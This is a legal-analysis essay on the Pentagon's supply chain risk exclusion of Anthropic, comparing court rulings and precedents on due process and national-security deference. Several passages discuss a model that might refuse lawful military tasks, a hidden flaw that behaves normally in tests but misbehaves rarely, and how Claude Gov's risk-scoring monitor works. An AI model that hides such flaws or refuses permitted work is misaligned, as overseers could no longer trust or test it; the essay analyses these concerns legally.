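The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply chain risk. An open refusal to change a contract might fall outside Section 3252, which covers adversaries who subvert systems, but within Section 4713, which covers any person who manipulates a product. Lin's finding that the wrong official assessed the risk also could not apply under Section 4713, because that law calls for recommendations from different officials.

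The statutes' wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about less intrusive measures, because both statutes require the same finding in nearly the same words. Hegseth had asserted in both cases that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon had considered the alternatives. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was reasonable for the Pentagon to want to end its dealings with Anthropic completely.

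The D.C. Circuit did have more to review. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19 and considered the company's response before reaffirming the exclusion in June. That exchange makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon never heard Anthropic's side, although it began only after Hegseth had called his decision final.

### Running models and future versions

The two courts also emphasized different facts about the technology. Lin focused mainly on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon was already running, because Michael had made that the center of his memo. The D.C. Circuit majority focused more on how Anthropic trains a model before delivering it. These facts are consistent, because Anthropic can decide how its next model will behave even though it cannot interfere with one already deployed.

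Lin also considered future versions of the model. The Pentagon tests each new version with requests like those it expects to make in practice, and decides whether to use it. The government gave her no evidence that this testing would miss a problem. Ordinary refusals, like the ones the CDC encountered, should often appear in these tests, and the Pentagon could then reject the version or ask for changes.

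A hidden flaw is more worrying, because testers cannot rule out that a model will behave normally in every test and misbehave only in some rare situation. But the government conceded that the same is true of other companies' models. To treat Anthropic differently, the Pentagon needed some reason to think that Anthropic was more likely to hide something. Anthropic had spent months openly explaining its restrictions and had offered to help replace Claude, which is evidence against that.

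The majority had a stronger argument about refusals that Anthropic does not hide. General principles can affect a model's behavior in ways its developer did not plan, and a company that objects to autonomous weapons may well train some reluctance into its next model. The argument is weaker when applied to the two uses in dispute. In the California case, the government did not contest that Anthropic's limits on military users were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority inferred that Claude might also refuse military tasks because Anthropic trains other restrictions into it, such as those on biological weapons. That may be right, but the Pentagon could have tested this by giving Claude Gov the tasks it was worried about.

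### Whether to believe the Pentagon

Both courts accepted that judges should give the government some benefit of the doubt on national security. Lin wrote that even "maximum deference" could not justify the exclusion, because the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic would commit sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority was more willing to accept a prediction from officials responsible for fighting wars if some facts supported it.

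They also disagreed about the social media posts. Lin treated them as evidence of the real reasons for the exclusion, and as proof that Hegseth had made up his mind before anyone assessed the risk. Katsas wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government has acted lawfully. His approach has some merit for routine political insults, but it is less convincing when an official announces and explains the decision in the same post.

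The courts disagreed most sharply over the First Amendment, which forbids the government to punish a company for its speech. Both held that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but they disagreed about whether it had caused the exclusion. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority found no connection. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when he rejected the contract term. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Michael had also written in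 his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." That sentence is the best evidence for Lin's view, because it comes from the official assessment rather than an angry post. The majority's strongest point is that the deadline, the refusal and the exclusion all concerned a contract term. The Pentagon may have had both motives, in which case the result depends on whether it would have gone as far if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin held that the government had to prove it would have, and had not done so.

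The government's arguments in the two cases are also hard to reconcile. The government won in the D.C. Circuit because the majority believed that Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term had caused the exclusion. In California, the government said that the risk would have remained whatever the contract allowed. If that is true, accepting the term on February 27 would not have removed the risk, and the refusal looks less like the real reason for the exclusion.

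### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, also from Bot Mutiny, reports that the company says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that American businesses could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

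Anthropic also claims a conflict with Lin's ruling. This is one of its weaker arguments, because the majority expressly accepted her reading of Section 3252 and a district judge's decision does not bind an appeals court. The scope of Section 4713 is a better reason for the full court to take the case. Any agency head can use that power, and only the D.C. Circuit reviews its use, so no other appeals court will have a chance to interpret the word "manipulate" differently.

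Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing by the full court. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, it could cancel the exclusion without ruling on free speech or how Claude works. It could also accept the majority's definition and still send the case back because the Pentagon had not properly considered less intrusive measures.

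In April the government appealed Lin's temporary order in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. An appeal from a temporary order normally loses its purpose once the judge issues a final one, so the government would have to appeal the August ruling to defend the Section 3252 exclusion. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's view of the facts or its conclusion that Anthropic's speech had nothing to do with the exclusion.

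## What hearing is a supplier owed before it is excluded?

The two courts that ruled on Anthropic's exclusion also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to hear the company's side first. Section 3252 and the 1260H list don't require advance notice, and Section 4713 lets an agency skip it in urgent cases. But the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process, so a company can be entitled to a hearing even if Congress did not provide one. For suppliers, a hearing usually means seeing the evidence and replying in writing.

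### A damaging label and a lost right

A company that wants a hearing must first show that the government took away something the Constitution protects. Harm the government does to its reputation is not enough by itself, but under the stigma-plus rule, that harm entitles the company to due process when it comes with the loss of a legal right or status.

Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, traced the rule to a 1971 Supreme Court case, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*. A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The Court held that she should have had notice and a chance to respond first. But in *Paul v. Davis* (1976), a man whose photograph police had put on a flyer of "active shoplifters" lost because the flyer hurt his reputation without changing his legal rights.

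The D.C. Circuit accepts two kinds of stigma-plus claim from government suppliers. A company can show that the government damaged its reputation and also formally or automatically barred it from some category of future contracts. Without such a bar, it must show that the stigma broadly prevents it from doing business at all, which is much harder. A dairy company that relied on government contracts for nearly all its business met this test in 1980, after officials had decided that it lacked integrity.

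Suppose the farm-lending agency publishes a report calling Northgate's software a security risk but still lets the company bid. To show a protected interest, Northgate would have to prove that the report had come close to destroying its business. If the agency also bars Northgate from its contracts for a year, the company has a protected interest even without a pending bid, because it has lost the right to be considered like everyone else. Calder has no protected interest because it only lost a competition.

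### Seeing the evidence before the decision

The rules for what a hearing must include come largely from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had designated two Iranian opposition groups together as a foreign terrorist organization. The D.C. Circuit held that the secretary of state had complied with the statute but violated the Constitution, which required her to notify the groups once she had tentatively decided to designate them, show them the unclassified evidence, and let them respond at least in writing.

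The secretary could keep classified evidence secret. She could also postpone the whole process if she showed a "particularized need", but a general appeal to national security was not enough.

In 2010 the court applied the rule to one of the same groups, which had asked the State Department to remove it from the list. The court held that letting the group submit its own evidence was not enough, because the group did not see the unclassified case against it until the decision was final.

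*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) extended the rule to business. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four companies developing wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by the committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. Ralls had argued its case to the committee but had never seen the evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. Ralls did not need to show stigma-plus, because it already owned the property it had to sell.

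*Ralls* matters for AI suppliers because the months of talks they may have with an agency before it excludes them do not amount to a hearing if they don't know what the agency is accusing them of.

### Hesai and the 1260H list

Hesai makes lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light, mainly for self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. The Pentagon put it on the 1260H list of Chinese military companies in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. While the case was pending, the Pentagon told the judge it had new information. On October 15 it withdrew the listing and immediately relisted Hesai, adding several new reasons and more evidence. Hesai could see the record only after the relisting was final.

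The trial judge upheld the new listing. He did not decide whether Hesai should have had a hearing, because he thought the lack of one had done no harm. On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously reversed his ruling.

The government did not dispute that the listing hurt Hesai's reputation. It argued that Hesai had lost no legal right, because the company had not named any contract, grant or loan it planned to seek. Garcia replied that Hesai had lost something by being disqualified from consideration. Listed companies cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and they cannot receive certain support from the Department of Energy. He left open whether a company with no interest in any of these opportunities could make the same claim.

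The government also said a company with advance notice might hide its ties to China by spinning off assets or concealing its ownership. Garcia accepted that such a danger could justify acting before giving notice, but said the government had not explained why it applied to Hesai. Hesai was publicly traded, and it knew the Pentagon was investigating it because it was already on the list. Garcia contrasted this with a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court let officials seize, without notice, a yacht that its owner could have moved out of reach or destroyed.

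Finally, the government argued that Hesai had not said what evidence it would have submitted or how that evidence would have changed the outcome. The court did not require Hesai to do so. When an agency completely fails to follow a required procedure, the D.C. Circuit will not call the error harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. Hesai had lost the chance to answer the Pentagon's evidence, including the material added in October.

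The government had a point, since Hesai had seen the unclassified record by the time of the appeal and could have told the court how it would have answered. But a judge would still have had to guess how the defense secretary would have reacted to that answer if he had heard it before deciding. The court's rule avoids this guesswork and gives agencies a reason to hold the hearing on time.

The court ordered the Pentagon to give Hesai a proper hearing but left the 2024 listing in place, as it had done with the Iranian groups' designations. It did not decide whether the Pentagon had adequate grounds to list Hesai. The Pentagon had also put Hesai on its new list in June 2026, and Garcia observed that in doing so it might already have repeated the same mistake.

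### Why DJI lost four days earlier

DJI, a Chinese drone maker, was on the same list and faced the same bars on government contracts. The Pentagon listed it in 2022, 2024 and 2025, each time without advance notice. Yet on August 14, 2026, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia wrote for another unanimous panel that DJI had not shown any protected interest.

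The cases differed because DJI's lawyers claimed on appeal only that the stigma was severe enough to broadly prevent the company from doing business. They mentioned that DJI could not sell to the Pentagon, but did not argue that this formal bar was enough. The court therefore refused to consider that argument, which Hesai won with four days later.

DJI could not prove the claim it did make. It said that one of its largest American contractors and another major client had stopped buying from it, and that several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But DJI also described itself as the market leader, and testimony cited by Garcia put its share of the global consumer drone market at 90%. The court said DJI had lost far too little business, but did not say how much a company must lose.

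A large AI developer would probably fail for the same reason, because it might keep most of its customers even if it lost every federal contract. It would do better to argue, as Hesai did, that the government had attached a damaging label to it and formally barred it from competing.

### What Anthropic knew, and when

Lin relied heavily on *Hesai* when she struck down Anthropic's exclusion under Section 3252 nine days later. The Pentagon had officially treated Anthropic as an "adversary" under that section. The company had also lost the right to be considered for defense work and, under Trump's order, for any federal work.

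The government replied that nobody could have taken the label very seriously, because Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave this little weight because she had already blocked the exclusion in March. She also said the label was damaging on its face. It made no difference that some agencies had been slow to carry out Trump's order.

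Anthropic therefore had a protected interest, and Lin turned to what the company had known before it lost that interest.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic learned |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth threatens to designate it a supply chain risk if it rejects the contract term |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce their decisions on social media |
| March 4 | It receives formal letters dated March 3; the Section 3252 exclusion takes effect immediately, with 30 days to appeal |
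| March 19 | The Pentagon sends its supporting materials, ten days after Anthropic sued |
| June 3 | The Pentagon considers Anthropic's response and reaffirms the Section 4713 exclusion |

In its D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic (2026) listed Hegseth's February 27 post as part of the decision it was challenging. If the court agreed, even the formal notice would have come five days after the decision.

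Lin acknowledged that Anthropic had known the Pentagon disliked its contract terms. But the company had not had a chance to dispute the factual basis for calling it a supply chain risk, because it learned that basis only after suing. Ralls had been in much the same position, having talked to the government at length without seeing the evidence.

The government argued that Anthropic could sue or ask the Pentagon to reconsider. Lin held that these later remedies were not enough without a strong reason for acting first, and she found none. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation. A flaw in a future model was not urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to deploy new models. The Pentagon had also audited the Anthropic technology it was already using, and the government did not claim that the audit had found wrongdoing.

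The judge expected that the Pentagon could still lawfully exclude many suppliers under Section 3252 without first holding a hearing, because the supplier was a foreign company without due process rights, the danger was urgent, or a hostile supplier did little federal business. Anthropic, however, was an American company with substantial government work, and the government had not shown that the danger was urgent.

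### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim against the Section 4713 exclusion. It held that the Pentagon had "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them.

This looks hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which the same court had required a hearing before the decision. The judges very probably knew about *Hesai*. The D.C. Circuit docket shows that on August 19, the day after the *Hesai* ruling, Anthropic sent them a letter attaching a new decision, and the government replied a week later. A panel of the court cannot overrule an earlier panel, so *Hesai* remains good law.

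The majority did not mention *Hesai* in the opening summary of its opinion. The rulings are easiest to reconcile through the exception for urgency. Morse says the court upheld an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds, and *Hesai* also allows a delay if the government shows a particular need for one. On this reading, the courts agreed on the general rule but disagreed about whether the Pentagon qualified for the exception.

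But an official's finding of urgency under the statute does not settle whether the government met the requirements of due process. In the 2001 case about the Iranian groups, the secretary of state followed the statute but still violated due process. The Pentagon also had to show why hearing from Anthropic first would have caused harm.

When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it emphasized that the country was in "an active military conflict." According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges also considered what urgency means under the statute to be a new and difficult question. A war makes a failure of military software more dangerous, but that does not explain why the Pentagon could not send Anthropic a four-page memo and wait for a reply, unless waiting would have made such a failure more likely.

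The majority's position is stronger for the June decision, which the Pentagon made after reading Anthropic's response. If the June decision had been the only one, the company would have had most of what *Hesai* requires. But by then the exclusion had been in force for three months, and the exchange could not restore the business Anthropic had already lost.

### Reasons for acting first

An agency may have evidence that it cannot safely reveal. Under the rule from the Iranian case, the agency has to disclose only the unclassified part, which can leave a company with very little to answer. In DJI's case, the Pentagon blacked out its entire explanation of how the company contributed to China's defense industry. But secrecy was no obstacle in Anthropic's case, because the government filed the whole record on the California court's public docket.

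A better reason for acting first is that a warning could help a hostile supplier do damage. Suppose Northgate can update its software remotely, and the farm-lending agency suspects it of working for a foreign government. If the agency sends Northgate its evidence, the company could copy the borrowers' records or delete the logs that show what it did. The agency would be right to block Northgate's access first. It could then give the company two weeks to reply before deciding whether to exclude it formally.

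Anthropic had no comparable access to the models on Pentagon systems. Hegseth had also warned its executives on February 24 that he might designate the company within days, so sending them the evidence as well would have added little to any danger from advance warning.

The Pentagon could also argue that defense contractors might have kept building Claude into new products while Anthropic prepared its reply. That might justify a short pause on new uses, with a prompt hearing before the Pentagon made the exclusion permanent.

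The Pentagon's schedule weakens the claim of urgency. Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep supplying it meanwhile. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon may have needed that long to switch suppliers safely, so the phase-out does not prove that officials thought Claude was harmless. But if they could rely on Claude for up to six more months, they could probably have waited the 30 days that Section 4713 normally gives a supplier to respond.

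### What Anthropic could have corrected

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works, which the company could easily have cleared up. The main fear in Michael's memo was interference during a military operation, but Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon is running it.

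Michael may have been thinking of the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that monitor requests as they come in and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor that gives each request a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the model's answer. An official who knew only the commercial product could easily have concluded that Anthropic could stop Claude in the middle of an operation.

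Michael also warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. This too was wrong, because a deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it. A short technical briefing could have corrected both errors before Hegseth signed anything.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations, a concern that would have been harder to answer. He later explained that, at a December 2025 meeting, its executives had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions, but a commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an attack. At a hearing, Anthropic could have disputed Michael's account of the meeting or offered to agree on exceptions in advance.

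These corrections might not have saved Anthropic's contracts. The Pentagon would still have disliked the company's two restrictions, and the D.C. Circuit majority relied mainly on how Anthropic trains Claude before delivery. But without the claim about interference during operations, Michael would have had to base his case on the risk from future versions of the model, and Hegseth would have had to consider whether the Pentagon's own testing could deal with that risk.

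The Pentagon reaffirmed the exclusion in June after receiving Anthropic's response, which is some evidence that an earlier hearing would not have changed the outcome either. But by June Hegseth had publicly called his decision final and was defending it in two courts. In the California case, the government's lawyers wrote that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action."

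## How far do courts defer on national security?

Judges reviewing a security decision nearly always begin by saying they will defer to the government, but this is a poor predictor of who will win. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described this kind of review as "extremely deferential" but ruled against the Pentagon, partly because it had misread a web post.

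A security decision usually combines several judgments, and courts defer much more on some than on others. Suppose the farm-lending agency excludes Northgate under Section 4713 because a foreign government's investment fund owns a third of the company and could press it to hand over borrowers' records. A judge would have to decide whether the statute covers that danger and whether the evidence shows the fund owns a third of Northgate. The agency's fear that the fund will apply pressure is a prediction, which no document can prove. Northgate might argue that the agency does not believe its own explanation and is really punishing the company's chief executive for criticizing the administration's farm policy.

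### What the statute means

Courts defer least to the executive on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, and the Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion made no exception for national security.

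The Pentagon had called the drug services company WuXi AppTec "indirectly affiliated" with two Chinese bodies. The 1260H statute covers companies that such bodies "directly or indirectly" own or control, and separately covers companies "affiliated with" them. Boasberg doubted that "indirectly" also applied to affiliation, but he did not need to decide because the Pentagon's evidence was insufficient either way.

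Independent judges cannot help a company much if Congress has written a broad definition. In 2021 a judge took "affiliated" in an older version of the law to mean something close to common control. The current law defines it as a "close formal or informal association." James Tysse, who argued the lidar maker Hesai's appeal, said in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that the government's reading would cover essentially any technology company operating in China, even an American one. Tysse was speaking as Hesai's lawyer, but a loose definition does make more of the decision depend on facts, and courts defer more to the government on those.

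### Whether the facts are right

A court must uphold an agency's factual finding if a reasonable person could accept the evidence for it as adequate, even if the judge thinks the agency was probably wrong. Two Chinese companies nevertheless persuaded judges that the Pentagon's evidence did not meet this standard.

The Pentagon put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on an earlier list of Chinese military companies in January 2021, which would have forced Americans to stop investing in it. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi's founder had received a state award for entrepreneurs and that the company planned to invest heavily in 5G networks and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing that March. He noted that hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the award, including some in the infant formula business, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon's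 evidence was accurate but did little to show a tie to the Chinese military. The Pentagon agreed to drop the listing two months later.

WuXi's case was simpler, because the Pentagon had its facts wrong. WuXi tests and manufactures drugs for other companies, and American customers provide about 70% of its revenue. The Pentagon listed it in June 2026, claiming in a single sentence that it had ties to the agency that manages China's state-owned companies, the agency that oversees China's defense technology, and the Chinese army. Boasberg rejected all three grounds and blocked the listing on August 7.

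The claim of state ownership came from the Pentagon's misreading of the web post. WuXi shares made up 5.32% of a fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker, but the Pentagon thought the fund held 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund's WuXi shares had been worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company, while a 5.32% stake would have been worth some $850 million. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reports the smaller figures as the court's own, but Boasberg said he did not need to adopt them because the Pentagon's reading was "flat-out wrong" on any calculation.

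To tie WuXi to the defense technology agency, the Pentagon cited five sets of drug studies that it said WuXi had conducted with universities the agency supervises. Its only source was a table of government approvals in which WuXi appeared as an outside laboratory. Other organizations had applied for the approvals, including the University of Michigan, for a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities. Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan "a Chinese military company."

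The tie to the army came from another entry in that table, for a study at a military hospital. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had applied for the approval, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

The government argued that a court should accept any plausible interpretation of the evidence. Boasberg agreed with the rule but said the Pentagon had misstated its evidence rather than interpreted it. He left open whether a tiny shareholding could count as ownership and whether laboratory work could count as a close association, because the Pentagon had never considered either question.

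The timing also raises doubts about the Pentagon's explanation. The Pentagon had briefly published the same one-sentence explanation in February, more than three months before the date on the internal report behind it. Boasberg did not rely on this, and an earlier draft of the report may have existed. Either way, officials could have checked the 5.32% figure by emailing WuXi, which had met with them twice and offered to answer more questions.

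### DJI and the missing explanation

The Pentagon did better on the facts against the drone maker DJI. A Chinese government commission had named DJI a "National Enterprise Technology Center," and the Pentagon found on that basis that the company was receiving help from China's military planning apparatus. A news article said that such centers receive cash subsidies and tax breaks. DJI replied that being eligible for benefits did not prove it had received any.

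Judge Garcia, writing for the D.C. Circuit on August 14, 2026, held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI had taken the lower tax rate. Companies usually do so when they can, and the article described many other subsidies DJI had sought and received. This is thin evidence for such a damaging label, since the commission had recognized 1,636 of these centers. But the Pentagon had read its source correctly, and courts accept a debatable inference much more readily than a misreading.

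DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said were technology centers too. Garcia answered that an agency must explain why it treats similar companies differently only if it has considered them. The Pentagon did not have to investigate every comparable company before listing one.

The company won on a different finding, that it "contributes" to China's defense industry. The court assumed that the law required this finding because both sides agreed that it did. The Pentagon had blacked out its explanation for the finding. The trial judge upheld it without reading the classified version, relying on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia sent the issue back because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave, and the blacked-out reasons might have had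 nothing to do with the lawyers' arguments.

The trial judge can now read the classified explanation and decide whether DJI's lawyers, one of whom has a top secret clearance, may see any of it. If they cannot, the judge will have to assess the evidence after hearing only the government's account. DJI remains on the list, and in June 2026 the Pentagon gave new reasons for including it.

### What a supplier might do

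Courts defer most when officials predict how someone will behave. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a security clearance to a laborer at a submarine base, partly because of his criminal record, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. The Court called predicting whether a person might compromise secrets "an inexact science at best" and left it to officials experienced in protecting secrets.

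The *Egan* decision is less useful to the government when a supplier challenges an exclusion. The Court said judges should stay out of national security matters unless Congress had specifically provided otherwise. Congress has done so for supply chain risks, most clearly by letting the D.C. Circuit review exclusions under Section 4713.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court deferred to the government's prediction even though free speech was at stake. American activists wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two foreign groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. Congress had made it a crime to train such groups. The government argued that even peaceful help would free up resources for violence and make the groups look legitimate. The Court upheld the ban 6–3, and said the government did not have to "conclusively link all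 the pieces in the puzzle." Justice Breyer, dissenting, wanted evidence that this kind of teaching would actually help terrorists. But the majority had findings from Congress and a sworn statement from a State Department official to support the prediction, and it refused to defer on what the First Amendment means.

Officials can therefore act on a danger that may never happen, as long as accurate facts give them some reason to fear it. If the foreign fund owns a third of Northgate, a judge would probably accept the farm-lending agency's concern even if the fund has never asked for a borrower's file. The concern would be unreasonable if the fund owned only 0.001%.

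The two Anthropic rulings depended partly on different predictions. The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned that Claude's training might make it decline a military task. That concern was much more modest than the fear of sabotage that Judge Lin rejected, and there was better evidence for it.

### Whether the stated reason is real

An official can have enough evidence for a decision and still misstate why he made it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census case that Lin relied on, the Supreme Court found that the evidence could support adding a citizenship question. The commerce secretary said he was adding it because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law, but the record showed that his staff had gone looking for an agency to make the request. The Court said judges did not have to show "a naivete from which ordinary citizens are free," and it sent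 the decision back.

The Court had deferred far more a year earlier in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country during his campaign, and as president he restricted entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. The Court considered his statements but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to security, and upheld it 5–4. Roberts wrote the majority opinion in both cases and presumably thought them consistent.

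The travel ban was a presidential decision about foreigners seeking to enter the country, an area where courts have long asked for very little justification. The census decision came from the Commerce Department, an agency that had to give genuine reasons under the APA. An agency that excludes an American supplier is in much the same position, except that it also claims expertise about a security threat.

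Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes to reconcile the two cases by making deference depend on the kind of decision the government has made. Courts would defer to an operational judgment, such as whether to use Claude in a classified system. If the government used a security power to impose a legal sanction, courts would check whether the sanction fit the danger the statute addresses and whether the record supported the stated reason.

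The distinction between operational decisions and sanctions works well for Defense Secretary Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, which affected work unrelated to the military. It works less well for the Section 4713 exclusion, because Hegseth used one document both to remove Claude from software that contractors build for the Pentagon, which is an operational decision, and to call Anthropic a national security risk, which is a sanction.

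In his dissent in the census case, Justice Thomas raised the broader objection that political opponents can always accuse the executive of bad faith, so courts that look for pretext will face a stream of such claims. This is a good reason not to let every disappointed supplier question officials under oath, but a weaker reason to ignore officials' public posts and the official justification, which a judge can compare without further investigation.

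### Which companies have won

| Company | Decision it challenged | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 2021 listing as a Chinese military company | Won a preliminary injunction | The facts did not show military ties |
| WuXi | 1260H listing | Won a preliminary injunction | The Pentagon misread its sources |
| DJI | 1260H listing | Won in part, still listed | The evidence of state assistance was adequate, but the court could not uphold a finding whose reasons it had not seen |
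| Hesai | 1260H listing | Won, still listed | The Pentagon gave it no hearing first |
| Anthropic | Section 3252 exclusion | Won on most claims | The statute did not cover its conduct, and the evidence, procedure and stated reasons were inadequate |
| Anthropic | Section 4713 exclusion | Lost, rehearing request pending as of November 20 | The majority read the statute broadly and found enough support for the Pentagon's concern |

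These results make the government look weaker in court than it probably is. Suing the Pentagon is expensive, and a company that knows the accusation is true has little reason to sue. Only a handful of listed companies have taken a case to a ruling. The government can remove a company from the list before a judge rules, and it has the most reason to do so when its evidence is poor.

Whether the evidence is secret also matters. In WuXi's case, the government did not claim to have any classified intelligence. Boasberg contrasted the case with *Strait Shipbrokers v. Blinken*, a 2021 sanctions case in which a shipping company failed to get an injunction. Part of that record was classified, and the State Department was still reconsidering its decision. An AI supplier facing extensive classified evidence will probably have worse odds than the table suggests.

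### If the model is a black box

An AI model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from them everything the model will do. Bloomberg reported that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in Anthropic's case, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable." The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of."

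There is a serious argument that a military has more to fear from an AI model than from a truck if it no longer trusts the maker. Engineers can take a truck apart to see how it works, but they can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations in which it will be used. For the rest, the buyer has to rely partly on the maker's honesty and competence.

This applies to every supplier, as the government conceded in California. Suppose the farm-lending agency's tests would miss a hidden flaw half the time, whoever made the software. If Northgate and Calder each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of planting one, the agency faces a 1 in 2,000 risk of an undetected flaw from each. To justify excluding only Northgate, it needs a reason to think Northgate is more likely to plant a flaw. If it had good evidence that Northgate's chance was 1 in 10, the risk would be 1 in 20, and an exclusion would be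 easy to defend. The difficulty of inspecting a model makes distrust of its maker more important, but does not show that the distrust is reasonable.

Katsas's worry about unpredictability does not depend on bad faith, and some models may well be less predictable than others. The Pentagon could test this by giving Claude and its rivals the same thousand military tasks and counting the refusals. A large difference would be strong evidence against Anthropic. Without some comparison, a judge cannot tell whether the Pentagon has identified a problem with Claude or with language models in general.

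The Pentagon also cannot give the answer it gave when DJI pointed to Volkswagen and Nissan, because it had already chosen to buy from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It could argue that a supplier that accepts every lawful use has less reason to hide a restriction. That difference is relevant, but a supplier planning sabotage would also have good reason to accept the contract and say nothing.

If the black box argument were enough by itself, an official could exclude any AI developer by saying he no longer trusted it. The argument also weakens the usual case for deference, which is that officials know more than judges, because officials cannot see everything inside the model either. Pentagon officials do know much more than judges about how the military uses Claude and how it performed in their tests, and a court should take that knowledge seriously.

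### Are judges competent to decide?

One argument for leaving these decisions to the military is that a judge who makes a mistake about military software does not have to command the troops who use it. The judge also sees only a written file, often months later. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. In September, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the D.C. Circuit docket summary.

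Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the Pentagon in court, but he agrees with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review." He thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. On this view, courts should still review the decision but trust the military more on operations.

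Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, who has run both the Pentagon and the CIA. They asked the court to rule against a sitting defense secretary, so they evidently thought a court was competent to decide the dispute. Their support does not prove that Hegseth was wrong about Claude, since none of them was responsible for the current decision.

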